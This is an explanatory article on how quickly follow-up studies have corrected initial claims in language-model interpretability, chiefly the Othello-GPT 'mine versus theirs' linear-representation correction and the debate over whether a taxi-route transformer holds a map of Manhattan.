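# Fast follow-up studies that corrected initial claims in interpretability and language-model science

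## What counts as a fast correction, and the tools needed to follow the cases

Researchers who study language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, often make striking claims, and others sometimes correct them within months or even days. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network to continue records of the board game Othello and found that it encoded the position on the board, but in a form that the simplest tool for reading a network's internal state could not recover. After about 20 hours of work, Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* confirmed that the network encodes the board but showed that the simplest tool can recover the position if it is used to identify which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, instead of which discs are black.

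The *initial claim* is the striking conclusion of the first paper, as its authors stated it. The *follow-up* is a later study, comment or blog post that tests this conclusion and argues for changing it. The *lag* is the time between the first public versions of the two, and a follow-up counts here as *fast* if the lag is about a year or less. This cut-off is a convention that roughly matches the interval between two rounds of the same annual conference.

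Because the definition uses the "first public version" of a correction, the lag in this case ends with Nanda's blog post. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later turned that result into a paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, which came out in September 2023, eleven months after the original preprint of October 2022. Wattenberg had also co-written the original, so one of the people corrected helped to write the correction. The lag also differs from the time the work took. By Nanda's account, the write-up took far longer than the experiments. The lag ends when the criticism appears, which may be long before most readers hear of it or accept it.

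### How a result and its reply reach readers

Researchers usually post a finished paper as a preprint, before peer review. In machine learning, most preprints go to arXiv, an open repository whose volunteer moderators screen submissions but don't peer-review them. According to its schedule, *Availability of submissions*, a paper that arrives by 14:00 US Eastern time on a Tuesday normally goes public at 20:00 that day. Papers that arrive by Friday's deadline wait until Sunday evening, and moderators can hold any paper longer. A critic who read a new preprint on Monday night and found a flaw on Tuesday morning could therefore, in principle, publish a reply by Tuesday night.

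That speed is under some strain. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 submissions to arXiv in September 2026, about twice the 20,569 of September 2024, and attributes part of the rise to AI tools. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two new papers a month. IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new rule, cites Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a few authors submit masses of weak papers, which delays good ones by days or weeks. A two-week hold matters a good deal to someone answering last week's paper, and publishing a blog post avoids it.

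Peer review takes months. For its previous round, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main venues, set a submission deadline of 24 September 2025 and scheduled reviews for 11 November and decisions for 22 January 2026, which were 48 and 120 days after the deadline. ICLR plans a faster current round, with papers due on 25 September 2026, reviews on 5 November and decisions on 16 December. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) set a deadline of 6 May 2026 and scheduled reviews for 22 July. Authors who post a preprint on deadline day therefore give critics six to eleven weeks to respond before any reviews arrive.

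Whether a critic can use those weeks depends a lot on what the authors share. Li and colleagues had released their code, data and the network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network behaves. Nanda could skip the training run and examine the trained network directly, and he writes that the project would have been impossible otherwise. When only the paper is public, a critic has to rebuild the experiment or examine only the reasoning and the reported numbers.

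A quick reply usually arrives without review too. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that critics turn to blogs and social media because machine-learning conferences offer no better venue. There, the size of a critic's following may count for more than the argument. A journal can force a retraction or print an erratum, but the big conferences leave the decision to a paper's authors, and their referees have only a few weeks to look for deep flaws. In one of their examples, a researcher found that a paper introducing a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned rival, but documented this only on Twitter, believing that the field would not value a paper about it. Much of the evidence is anecdotal, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, because few people have studied what happens to papers after publication.

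As a remedy, Schaeffer and colleagues propose a conference track for refutations and critiques. NeurIPS published their proposal as a position paper in 2025, and for 2026 it has adopted a narrower official track for studies that try to reproduce earlier results. According to the track's announcement, *MLRC 2026*, failures and partial failures are as welcome as confirmations. But a study must first be accepted by a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, so the track gives follow-ups more standing but does little to speed them up.

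### What the experiments measure

A *language model* takes a sequence of *tokens* (words or fragments of words) and gives a probability for each token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Models learn this through *next-token prediction*, in which a training program runs the network over a large amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights to lower $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Tokens can also represent moves in a game. Li and colleagues treated each Othello game as a sentence and used a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They did not give the model the rules or a picture of the board.

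As a network processes a sequence, it computes *activations*, lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. The Othello network has eight layers, and each produces 512 numbers for every move so far. Some of these numbers may together encode something a person would recognise, such as whether a given square is empty. If they encode the state of what the training data describe, such as a game board or a street map, researchers call the encoding a *world model*.

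To test whether a model's activations encode a property, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate classifier that predicts the property from the activations. A *linear* probe uses only weighted sums. For a board square that can be black, white or empty, it computes $Wx$, where $x$ holds the 512 activations and $W$ is a table of learned weights, and picks the state with the largest of the three scores. A *nonlinear* probe adds a hidden layer. It computes $W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so it can combine activations in ways that no weighted sum can.

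Suppose two activations, $a$ and $b$, are each either $+1$ or $-1$. A linear probe can detect the sign of $a$ or the sign of $b$, but not whether the signs match. Its score has the form $ua+vb+c$. A positive score for both matching pairs requires $c>0$, while a negative score for both mismatched pairs requires $c<0$, so no linear probe can satisfy both conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can detect whether the signs match.

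The extra power can also make a probe's success misleading. Nanda points out that, in the extreme case, a strong enough probe could extract only the list of moves from the activations and then compute the board itself, so its success would not be evidence that the network had computed the board. Even when a probe reads off something the network did compute, the network may not use that information, which could be a by-product.

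Researchers therefore use an *intervention*, in which they change the activations partway through the computation and observe whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a single disc flipped, say from white to black, with the rest of the board unchanged. Then they checked whether the network's predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board. If they do, the encoding plays some causal part in the predictions.

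Other disputes are about test scores. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. The *metric* is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score, and different metrics can give the same output very different scores. If the right answer is 1234 and the model prints 1235, a metric that requires the exact number gives zero, while one that counts correct digits gives 75%.

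A score is hard to interpret without a *control*, a comparison condition that shows what the result would be if the claimed cause were absent. Li and colleagues measured the share of positions in which the network's top-ranked move was illegal. After training on 20 million random games, that share was 0.01%. Their control was the same network before any training, which had a share of 93.29%, so the architecture alone does not produce legal play.

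The remaining worry is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on the answer key can score well without any skill at the task. In Othello, the equivalent problem is that a network may have memorised games. Li and colleagues addressed this by building a new training set that left out every game opening on the square C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, and the network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. They add that different orders of play can lead to the same position, so some test positions may have appeared in training even though the move sequences had not. Outside critics of a commercial model cannot run a check like this when the training data are secret, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

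### What a follow-up can do to a claim

Some follow-ups *reverse* the initial claim. "Privacy for Free?", a prize-winning 2022 conference paper, claimed that models trained on a much smaller, synthetic version of a dataset can be both useful and private. In a reply described by Schaeffer and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues argued that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline in statistical tests, and that the paper's proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion. If correct, these objections refute almost all of the paper's claim.

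Perhaps more often, the result survives but its scope narrows. Shumailov and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that generative models will degrade quickly as they train on the output of earlier models, an effect called model collapse. Critics answered that the experiments trained each new model only on output from the one just before it. They found little or no degradation when models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data. The collapse follows from the original assumption, but researchers still dispute whether anyone would train a model that way.

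A follow-up can also keep the data and change the interpretation. Several papers reported that networks trained to keep track of their own location had developed internal patterns like those in the brains of mammals, and attributed these patterns to the task itself. Critics agreed that the patterns were there, but said the researchers had built them in through design choices whose effect wasn't obvious. Schaeffer was among the critics both here and in the dispute over model collapse, where several of his co-authors joined him, so their summary of the two disputes is not independent.

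A single exchange can fall under more than one of these headings. Nanda reversed Li and colleagues' conclusion about the form of the encoding but strengthened their main claim, that the encoding exists. Whether a follow-up counts as a correction therefore depends largely on which sentence of a paper one takes as the initial claim, and a critic who picks too strong a sentence can refute something the authors never maintained. Follow-ups can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a case in which researchers published a refutation of a proposed defence against adversarial inputs (inputs altered on purpose to fool a network), then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

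### The seven cases

Each of the seven cases began with a striking claim about language models, or about small networks of the same design, and drew a public follow-up that argued for changing the claim. Three concern what a network represents internally: the Othello board, a map of Manhattan in a network trained on taxi routes, and what a model takes to be true. The other four concern abilities: whether they appear suddenly as models grow, whether GPT-3.5 passed tests of theory of mind (the capacity to attribute beliefs to others), whether models trained to reason step by step fail on puzzles beyond a certain size, and whether random rewards during training can improve a model's mathematics. Six of the follow-ups were fast, and the seventh, which took more than two years, is included for comparison. The cases were selected because they had been challenged, so they can't be used to estimate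 how common such challenges are.

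## How a model trained on Othello moves represents the board

Li and colleagues trained their Othello network to investigate whether a network trained only to predict the next token can come to represent the process that produces the tokens. Some researchers think it can, while others think it learns only "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between tokens. The question is hard to settle with English text because nobody can write down the complete state of the world behind a paragraph. In a board game, a short program can compute the exact position after any list of moves, so researchers can compare that position with the network's activations.

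Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the centre of an 8×8 board, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more enemy discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A filled square never becomes empty again, but its disc can change colour many times, and one move can flip discs several squares away. The list of moves is therefore enough to tell which squares are filled, but finding the colours requires working through all the flips.

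### The initial claim: an accurate but nonlinear board

Li and colleagues also trained a second copy of the network on about 140,000 championship games between human players. This copy's top move was illegal 5.17% of the time. The follow-ups used the network trained on random games.

Li and colleagues trained probes on each of the model's eight layers to classify every square as black, white or empty. The linear probes did badly, with an error rate of 20.4% at best, after the third layer, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had a hidden layer, did much better, and their error rate fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh. On the untrained network, the hidden layer hardly helped, and the error rate stayed above 25%. It is therefore unlikely that the nonlinear probes were computing the board from the moves on their own.

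An error rate of 20% sounds moderate, but a probe can get close to it while knowing almost nothing about colour. Li and colleagues give 52.95% as the error rate of a probe that always answers "empty". (A footnote in their paper gives 47% instead, but the larger figure fits the game. After $t$ moves there are $4+t$ discs on 64 squares, which averages about 53% over a full game.) Now take a probe that recognises every empty square and tosses a coin for the colour of each disc. It errs on half of the occupied squares:

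$$0.5 \times 52.95\% \approx 26.5\%$$

The linear probes on the untrained network get roughly that score. The best linear probe on the trained network is only six points better. Even if it made no mistakes about empty squares, it would get the colour of about 39% of the discs wrong.

The intervention was the stronger part of the evidence. To make the probe report an altered board $B'$ that differed in a single square, Li and colleagues measured the mismatch $\mathcal{L}$ between the nonlinear probe's output $p_\theta(x)$ and this altered board, and adjusted the activations $x$ in small steps to reduce the mismatch:

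$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

This is the same kind of calculation used to train a probe, but it changes the activations, with step size $\alpha$, and keeps the probe's weights fixed. Later layers partly undo a single adjustment because they also use activations that still reflect the old board, so the procedure repeats the adjustment at every layer from the starting layer to the last.

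To score the result, the researchers counted the legal moves on the altered board and took the same number of top-ranked moves from the network. Each illegal move included and each legal move left out counted as an error. Over 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it. On a second set of 1,000 altered boards that could never arise in legal play, it averaged 0.06 errors with the intervention and 2.59 without it. Memorised games can't easily explain the second result, because no game in the training data could have led to those boards.

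A linear probe failed, a nonlinear one succeeded, and edits guided by the nonlinear probe changed the network's moves as predicted. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board and that this representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The claim of nonlinearity conflicted with the *linear representation hypothesis*, an assumption behind much interpretability research. According to this hypothesis, networks encode each feature as a direction in the space of activations, so a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the feature.

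### The follow-up: "mine" and "theirs"

Nanda published his post in March 2023, about five months after the preprint. He suspected that the preprint's techniques were too powerful, and he saw two possible explanations for its results. The network might encode the board nonlinearly, or it might linearly encode simpler features from which the nonlinear probe computed the board. He favoured the second explanation but counted the successful interventions as moderate evidence for the first.

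Nanda's clue came from individual neurons, the single units inside a layer. Some were active on every other move, on odd moves in one game and on even moves in another. A neuron in layer 5 responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on black's turn, and to the reverse colours on white's turn. In both cases, the player about to move has an enemy disc on D1 and a friendly one on E2. Nanda later found that the neuron also seems to respond only when C0 is empty (he numbers the rows from zero). Because the three squares lie on a diagonal, these conditions mean that the player can legally move to C0 and trap the disc on D1.

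Describing discs as "mine" and "theirs" suits the task because the network predicts moves for both players. If every disc flips, black's legal moves become white's, so the network can use one rule for either player instead of separate rules for black and white.

It also explains why the linear probes failed. The colour of a disc depends on whose turn it is and on whose disc it is:

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
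|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move ("mine") | Black |
| Black | Opponent ("theirs") | White |
| White | Player to move ("mine") | White |
| White | Opponent ("theirs") | Black |

A disc is white when either white is to move or the disc is "theirs", but not both, a relation called *exclusive-or*. If the activations encode each condition along its own direction, reading the colour requires detecting whether two signs match, which no linear probe can do, however much data it trains on. A probe with a hidden layer can, and Nanda guessed that the original nonlinear probe had learned to read both features and combine them in this way.

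The problem disappears if the player to move is always the same, because colour and ownership then carry the same information. Nanda trained one linear probe only on positions with black to play and another only on positions with white to play, and each was nearly perfect. The black-to-play probe also worked fairly well on white-to-play positions after he swapped its labels, although it did worse in the corners. The two probes had learned almost exactly opposite directions, so a single linear probe trained on all positions has to fit a direction that reverses after every move. His test was a little easier than the original one, because he left out the first and last few moves of each game, where the network behaved oddly.

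Researchers disagreed beforehand about what the result would be. Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted, in a discussion with Wattenberg, that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg expected the representation to be truly nonlinear. This account is second-hand, but Wattenberg, a co-author of the initial claim, commented on Nanda's post before it came out and had little reason to let a false account stand.

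By Nanda's own account, the interventions were the weakest part of his post. He reversed a square's "mine or theirs" coordinate in a handful of positions, and the predicted moves mostly changed as they should, but he had to tune the size of the change and sometimes the layer. Nanda and colleagues replaced these case studies with a systematic test in September 2023. They trained a single linear probe for all positions, labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty", and compared it with the two older kinds. Here are the accuracies in per cent at eight successive depths in the network:

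| Depth | Linear, black/white/empty | Nonlinear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The linear probe with the new labels beats the nonlinear probe with the old ones at every depth. The linear probe with the old labels levels off at 75%, close to the 73.5% that a probe would score by recognising empty squares and guessing colours. These figures are best compared only with each other, because the two papers can't have measured their baselines in the same way. For an untrained network, Nanda and colleagues report accuracies between 34% and 37%, but the error rates of Li and colleagues imply more than 71%.

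For the intervention, Nanda and colleagues replaced the step-by-step adjustment with vector addition. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction, multiplied by a constant, to the activations at every layer. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 2.72 errors with no intervention, 0.12 with the older nonlinear method and 0.10 with vector addition. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 with no intervention. The main result is that adding one fixed vector per layer worked about as well as a search guided by a nonlinear probe, since the gap between 0.12 and 0.10 is too small to matter much.

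### Which part of the initial claim was wrong

Nanda and colleagues write that their results "do not contradict" those of the first paper, but add to the understanding of such world models. This is true for most of the first paper's results. Linear probes for black and white failed in the new experiments too. The network does encode the board and use it, and the follow-up strengthened that claim. Nanda called the strengthening slight, since he had already believed that networks of this kind could learn a model of their data.

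The claim that the representation is essentially nonlinear is harder to defend. It holds if "the board" means absolute colours, which a weighted sum of the activations cannot recover, but it is wrong about how the network stores the position. Nanda and colleagues describe it in their introduction as a claim that their work revises. Li and colleagues had hedged it with "appears" and presented it as an inference from the probes.

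The mistake lay in the labels, not in the data, statistics or controls. Black and white were the obvious labels for a person looking at a board. The intervention could not have exposed the mistake, because the player to move is fixed in any single position, so changing a disc from white to black is the same edit as changing its owner. A gradual adjustment guided by the nonlinear probe could therefore succeed by pushing the activations along the linear "mine or theirs" direction. Since the intervention would work whether the representation was linear or nonlinear, its success was good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board, but weak evidence about the form of that representation.

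Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes the same point with a different baseline. His baseline classifier uses a simple summary of the moves, which records whether anyone has played on a square, who did, and how long ago, but ignores all flips. It correctly labels squares as black, white, or empty 80% of the time. On the same released network, a linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, so its success is no evidence that the network tracks flips. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 98.6%, compared with 81% for the baseline, which closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

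Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white reached 89.2% accuracy and closed only 45% of its gap. That figure probably understates what such a probe can do, because he trained on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the earlier studies, and he describes his accuracies as lower bounds. An error rate of 1.7%, as reported in the original paper, would close about nine-tenths of the same gap. His paper is a single-author preprint, but its comparison is simple and supports the correction.

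### How the network uses the board

A linear readout made the network easier to analyze. Nanda and colleagues first traced how it computes which squares are empty. Each layer contains *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier moves to the current one. A probe can tell filled squares from empty ones with 76.8% accuracy just before the first heads and 98.9% right after them. Some heads attend only to the player's own earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. This supports the relative encoding with evidence from the network itself, which doesn't depend on how anyone labelled a probe.

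The colours are harder to explain. The network has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time as a person would. Nanda and colleagues found another linear direction for discs that the latest move flipped. When they subtracted it for one such disc, the network tended to predict moves as if the flip had not happened, with 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 without the edit. They took this as a hint about how the network builds the board, but did not explain the full mechanism.

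They also found that the board doesn't account for everything the network does. If the network worked out the position first and the legal moves second, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. But from about move 30 onwards, the network's output, read from an intermediate layer, often gives the right set of legal moves while the probes at that layer still get some squares wrong. The pattern held when the test required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only those that make the moves legal.

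One possible reason is that late in the game most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so shortcuts work well. Yet when Nanda and colleagues altered the network's representation of the board in late positions, its predictions still followed the change, with 0.11 errors on average, compared with 1.99 without the intervention. The network seems to have more than one way to reach its answer, and to use its representation of the board even when a shortcut exists.

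In 2024, Lin, Schonbrun, Karvonen and Rager argued in a blog post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, that much of the network consists of local rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) quote an example in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". Such a rule is often right but sometimes wrong. Enough of them together could produce an accurate board without anything like the general rule for flipping discs.

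Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale by fitting a small decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. To check whether these neurons affect the model's predictions, they chose two patterns that can make the same square a legal move, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons associated with one of them. The probability the model gave the move fell by 0.057 on average where that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 where only the other pattern did.

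This supports the account only in part. The network's choice of legal moves stayed 99.4% accurate even with those neurons switched off, and Singh and colleagues say they must be missing other mechanisms. The two studies also aren't independent, since Karvonen and Rager worked on both. Local rules are compatible with a represented board, because many of them take the state of certain squares as input. But they do count against the idea that the network has learned the rules of Othello as a person would state them.

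The network might still have stored the board twice, once in the linear form and once in another. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe that identified the state of a square with 99.4% accuracy, removed the two directions it relied on from the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe reached only 33%, and they conclude that the representation is unique. That figure is oddly low, because a probe that always answered "empty" would be right 46% of the time in Garg's sample. The details of training or scoring may explain the difference. The test also covered only one layer and used only linear probes, so it can rule out a second linear copy in that layer but not a nonlinear one.

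### Other networks and other rules

The results so far come from one trained network, but replications make it unlikely that its linear board representation was an accident of one training run. Singh and colleagues report that Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found linear board representations even in a network with one layer and one attention head, and stronger ones in deeper networks. In *How GPT learns layer by layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained their own eight-layer version and found that linear probes for own, enemy and empty squares became more accurate in deeper layers.

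Du and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels, which is relevant because the first study's error was in its labels. A *sparse autoencoder* learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of patterns while using only a few at a time, and researchers then look at what each pattern responds to. Some patterns seemed to indicate discs that no later move can flip. But these results varied between training runs, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may respond to simpler things that go with such discs, such as edges and corners. Researchers have to name each pattern afterwards and can still choose the wrong name. The released network is still a standard test bed for both methods, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) applies them to detecting rule violations.

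Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same games, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With 2 million games, the rate was between 7.6% and 16.6%, so avoiding illegal moves almost entirely takes a great deal of data. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, even the fully trained ones erred in 2.8% to 6.2% of cases.

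Because probes can mislead, Yuan and Søgaard instead looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how well the two then matched. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and consider this much stronger evidence that the models learned the board than the earlier probes provided. The result shows that different models arrive at similar internal structures. But models that had all learned the same shortcuts would also match, so agreement between models can't replace a test against the actual board.

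Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules of Othello rather than the model. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs flip. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked in every variant. When a network had learned two games at once, directions found for one game altered its representation of the board in the other almost as effectively as directions found for that other game.

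A third variant kept the rules but scrambled the tokens that stand for the squares. In a network trained on both the normal and the scrambled game, the two sets of probe directions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of about 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of one set, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The network had learned the same arrangement for both games, up to a rotation. These studies show that the Othello result is reproducible, but they provide less evidence about networks trained on language. All the networks were small and trained on board games with two symmetric players, where "mine" and "theirs" are natural categories.

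### What the case supports about linear representation

Nanda and colleagues trace the linear representation hypothesis to 2013 work on word vectors and describe it as controversial and without conclusive empirical support. Part of its appeal is practical. In networks of this design, each component adds its output to a running total, so a feature that is a weighted sum of the numbers in that total can be split into each component's contribution. One reason to expect linear features is that each layer begins by multiplying its input by tables of weights, which can easily pick out directions.

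The Othello case supports the linear representation hypothesis mainly because the prediction could have failed. The best available evidence pointed to a nonlinear representation, but people who trusted the hypothesis correctly predicted a linear one underneath. Nanda calls this moderate evidence and lists reasons for caution. Othello is far simpler than language. If the network uses two directions for each square, the board takes up 128 of its 512 dimensions, which is feasible because the network has no other task. A language model has to represent a vast number of features and may do so more compactly.

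The hypothesis also doesn't specify which features to look for. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with an analogy that Wattenberg contributed. Imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. This is a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second may be more natural because Newton's formula uses the square. But if researchers may redefine the feature whenever a linear probe fails, no result can count against the hypothesis. A better fit alone wouldn't justify new labels, but the Othello labels also had separate support from the heads that attend to one player's moves and from the interventions with a single vector.

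The strongest version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which every feature is a single direction, is false. Engels and colleagues showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) that some language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and use the circle for calculations such as "two days after Monday". A circle needs two dimensions, but this is a mild exception because a weighted sum of the model's activations still gives each coordinate.

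Csordás and colleagues found a more serious exception to linear representation in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). They trained small recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one token at a time, to repeat a sequence. The networks distinguished positions by the size of the activations, not their direction, so no fixed set of directions belonged to any one position. Together with the Othello results, this suggests that a linear representation is a good first guess. When a linear probe fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels or the network may use another format, and it takes further experiments to find out which.

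### Whether the board is reliable

Reading the board from a network's activations with 99% accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network follows the rules everywhere. High averages over random games can hide rare positions where it fails, and an opponent can look for those positions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports such a test on chess networks trained on up to 16 million games, each with a probe for the state of the board. The networks played against programs designed to bring about illegal moves, starting from 1,000 different ten-move openings. For most of the networks, at least one program succeeded nearly every time, and the paper concludes that the implicit world models "are not sound".

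*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) contrasts the early probing results on Othello with later evidence from Vafa and colleagues that the network's representation of the board is fragile, especially where two different positions allow the same legal moves. The difference between such positions doesn't matter for predicting the next move, but it can matter a few moves later. Vafa and colleagues also ran the same kind of test on a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan.

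## Whether a model trained on taxi routes holds a map of Manhattan

In the taxi case, the initial claim was the sceptical one. In a June 2024 preprint, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues reported that networks could give nearly flawless directions through Manhattan while being "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". About 27 months later, in September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of one of those networks in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found a largely accurate map. The Othello follow-up took five months.

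### The initial claim: good directions, incoherent map

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. They built three sets of routes. The first held about 2.9 million routes, each the shortest path between the pickup and drop-off points of a real taxi ride. The second added simulated traffic, so that the best path varied. The third held 91 million random walks, which took a random legal turn at every intersection and whose endpoints were used as the destinations. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination, the turns and an end marker. They trained *transformers*, the design behind GPT models and the Othello network, on these sequences. The one trained on random walks had 1.5 billion weights.

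All three networks did well on the usual tests. Their top-ranked next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the last layer in more than 90% of cases. They did worse on two new tests, called compression and distinction:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position probe | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
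| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

The new tests are based on a definition that applies to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for which state each move leads to. Vafa and colleagues say that a model *recovers* such a world if, after any sequence of moves, it can generate every legal continuation and no illegal ones. They prove that perfect next-move prediction is enough for recovery, but nearly perfect prediction is possible without any representation of the world. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that always gives every column the same probability has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.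 For the same reason, only a long continuation would reveal the model's failure.

The compression test therefore uses long continuations. It picks an intersection and a destination at random, then two different routes of equal length to that intersection. The taxi is in the same state after either route, so the model should allow the same continuations. The test samples 30 continuations after the first route and checks whether the model gives every token in them a probability above 1% after the second route. The pair fails if any token is below that threshold. The distinction test checks whether the model separates two different states by the continuations that are legal in only one of them.

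The results depend on the 1% threshold, but no setting gave good scores on every measure. At a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk model's compression score rises to 0.99, but its recall on the distinction test falls to 0.11 because the model now also accepts many illegal continuations.

Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes to show what the failures look like. They sampled 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations and had the model generate a route for each. The algorithm starts with every intersection in its true place and follows the routes one turn at a time. It draws the real street if one matches the turn. Otherwise it adds a new street, choosing the end point within half a mile that lets it follow the longest stretch of the remaining route. The random-walk model's map was a tangle, with streets labelled north-west that run east and others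 that would have to pass above neighbouring streets.

A few random errors could in principle produce a map this tangled. As a control, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and randomly relabelled turns at the model's own error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Isolated, random errors therefore don't explain the tangle, but errors from losing track of the taxi's position might, since they could affect a route differently from one wrong label in an otherwise correct list.

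The detour test measures whether this matters in practice. The model generates a route one turn at a time, and with a set probability the researchers replace its turn with another legal one from which the destination can still be reached. The replacement is either random or the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. For the network trained on shortest paths, replacing 1% of turns at random cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The network trained on random walks was much more robust, producing valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced at random and 74% with three-quarters replaced. When three-quarters were replaced with its lowest-ranked legal turns instead, 51% of its routes were valid.

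Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on Othello and seating puzzles. The Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set of small seating puzzles but scored 0.21 on compression. They concluded that models can do a task well with an incoherent world model, but that the incoherence makes them fragile on related tasks. MIT put it more bluntly for the public in *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), writing that the Manhattan model gave its directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city".

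### The follow-up: looking for the map in the activations

Except for the position probe, these tests examine only a model's outputs. Beckmann and colleagues point out that a model could produce a bad route because its map is bad, or because it locates the taxi poorly on a good map. To tell the two apart, they analysed the activations of the released random-walk model.

They averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average from each, which gave one direction per intersection. To locate the taxi on a new route, they looked for the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. This adds little to the initial paper, whose probe had already read the position correctly 99% of the time.

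The *teleportation* edit tests whether the network uses these directions. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one move from its goal, and intersection T is also one move from the goal but requires a different turn. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction for X from the activations and added the one for T:

$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

If the network reads its position from these directions, it should now choose the turn that leads from T to the goal. In 200 test scenes it did so 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used randomly chosen intersections. In a larger run, the edit worked at least once for 99.3% of the 4,202 testable intersections, and in more than half the scenes for 94.0%. The 94.0% figure is more informative because a single success is easy to achieve.

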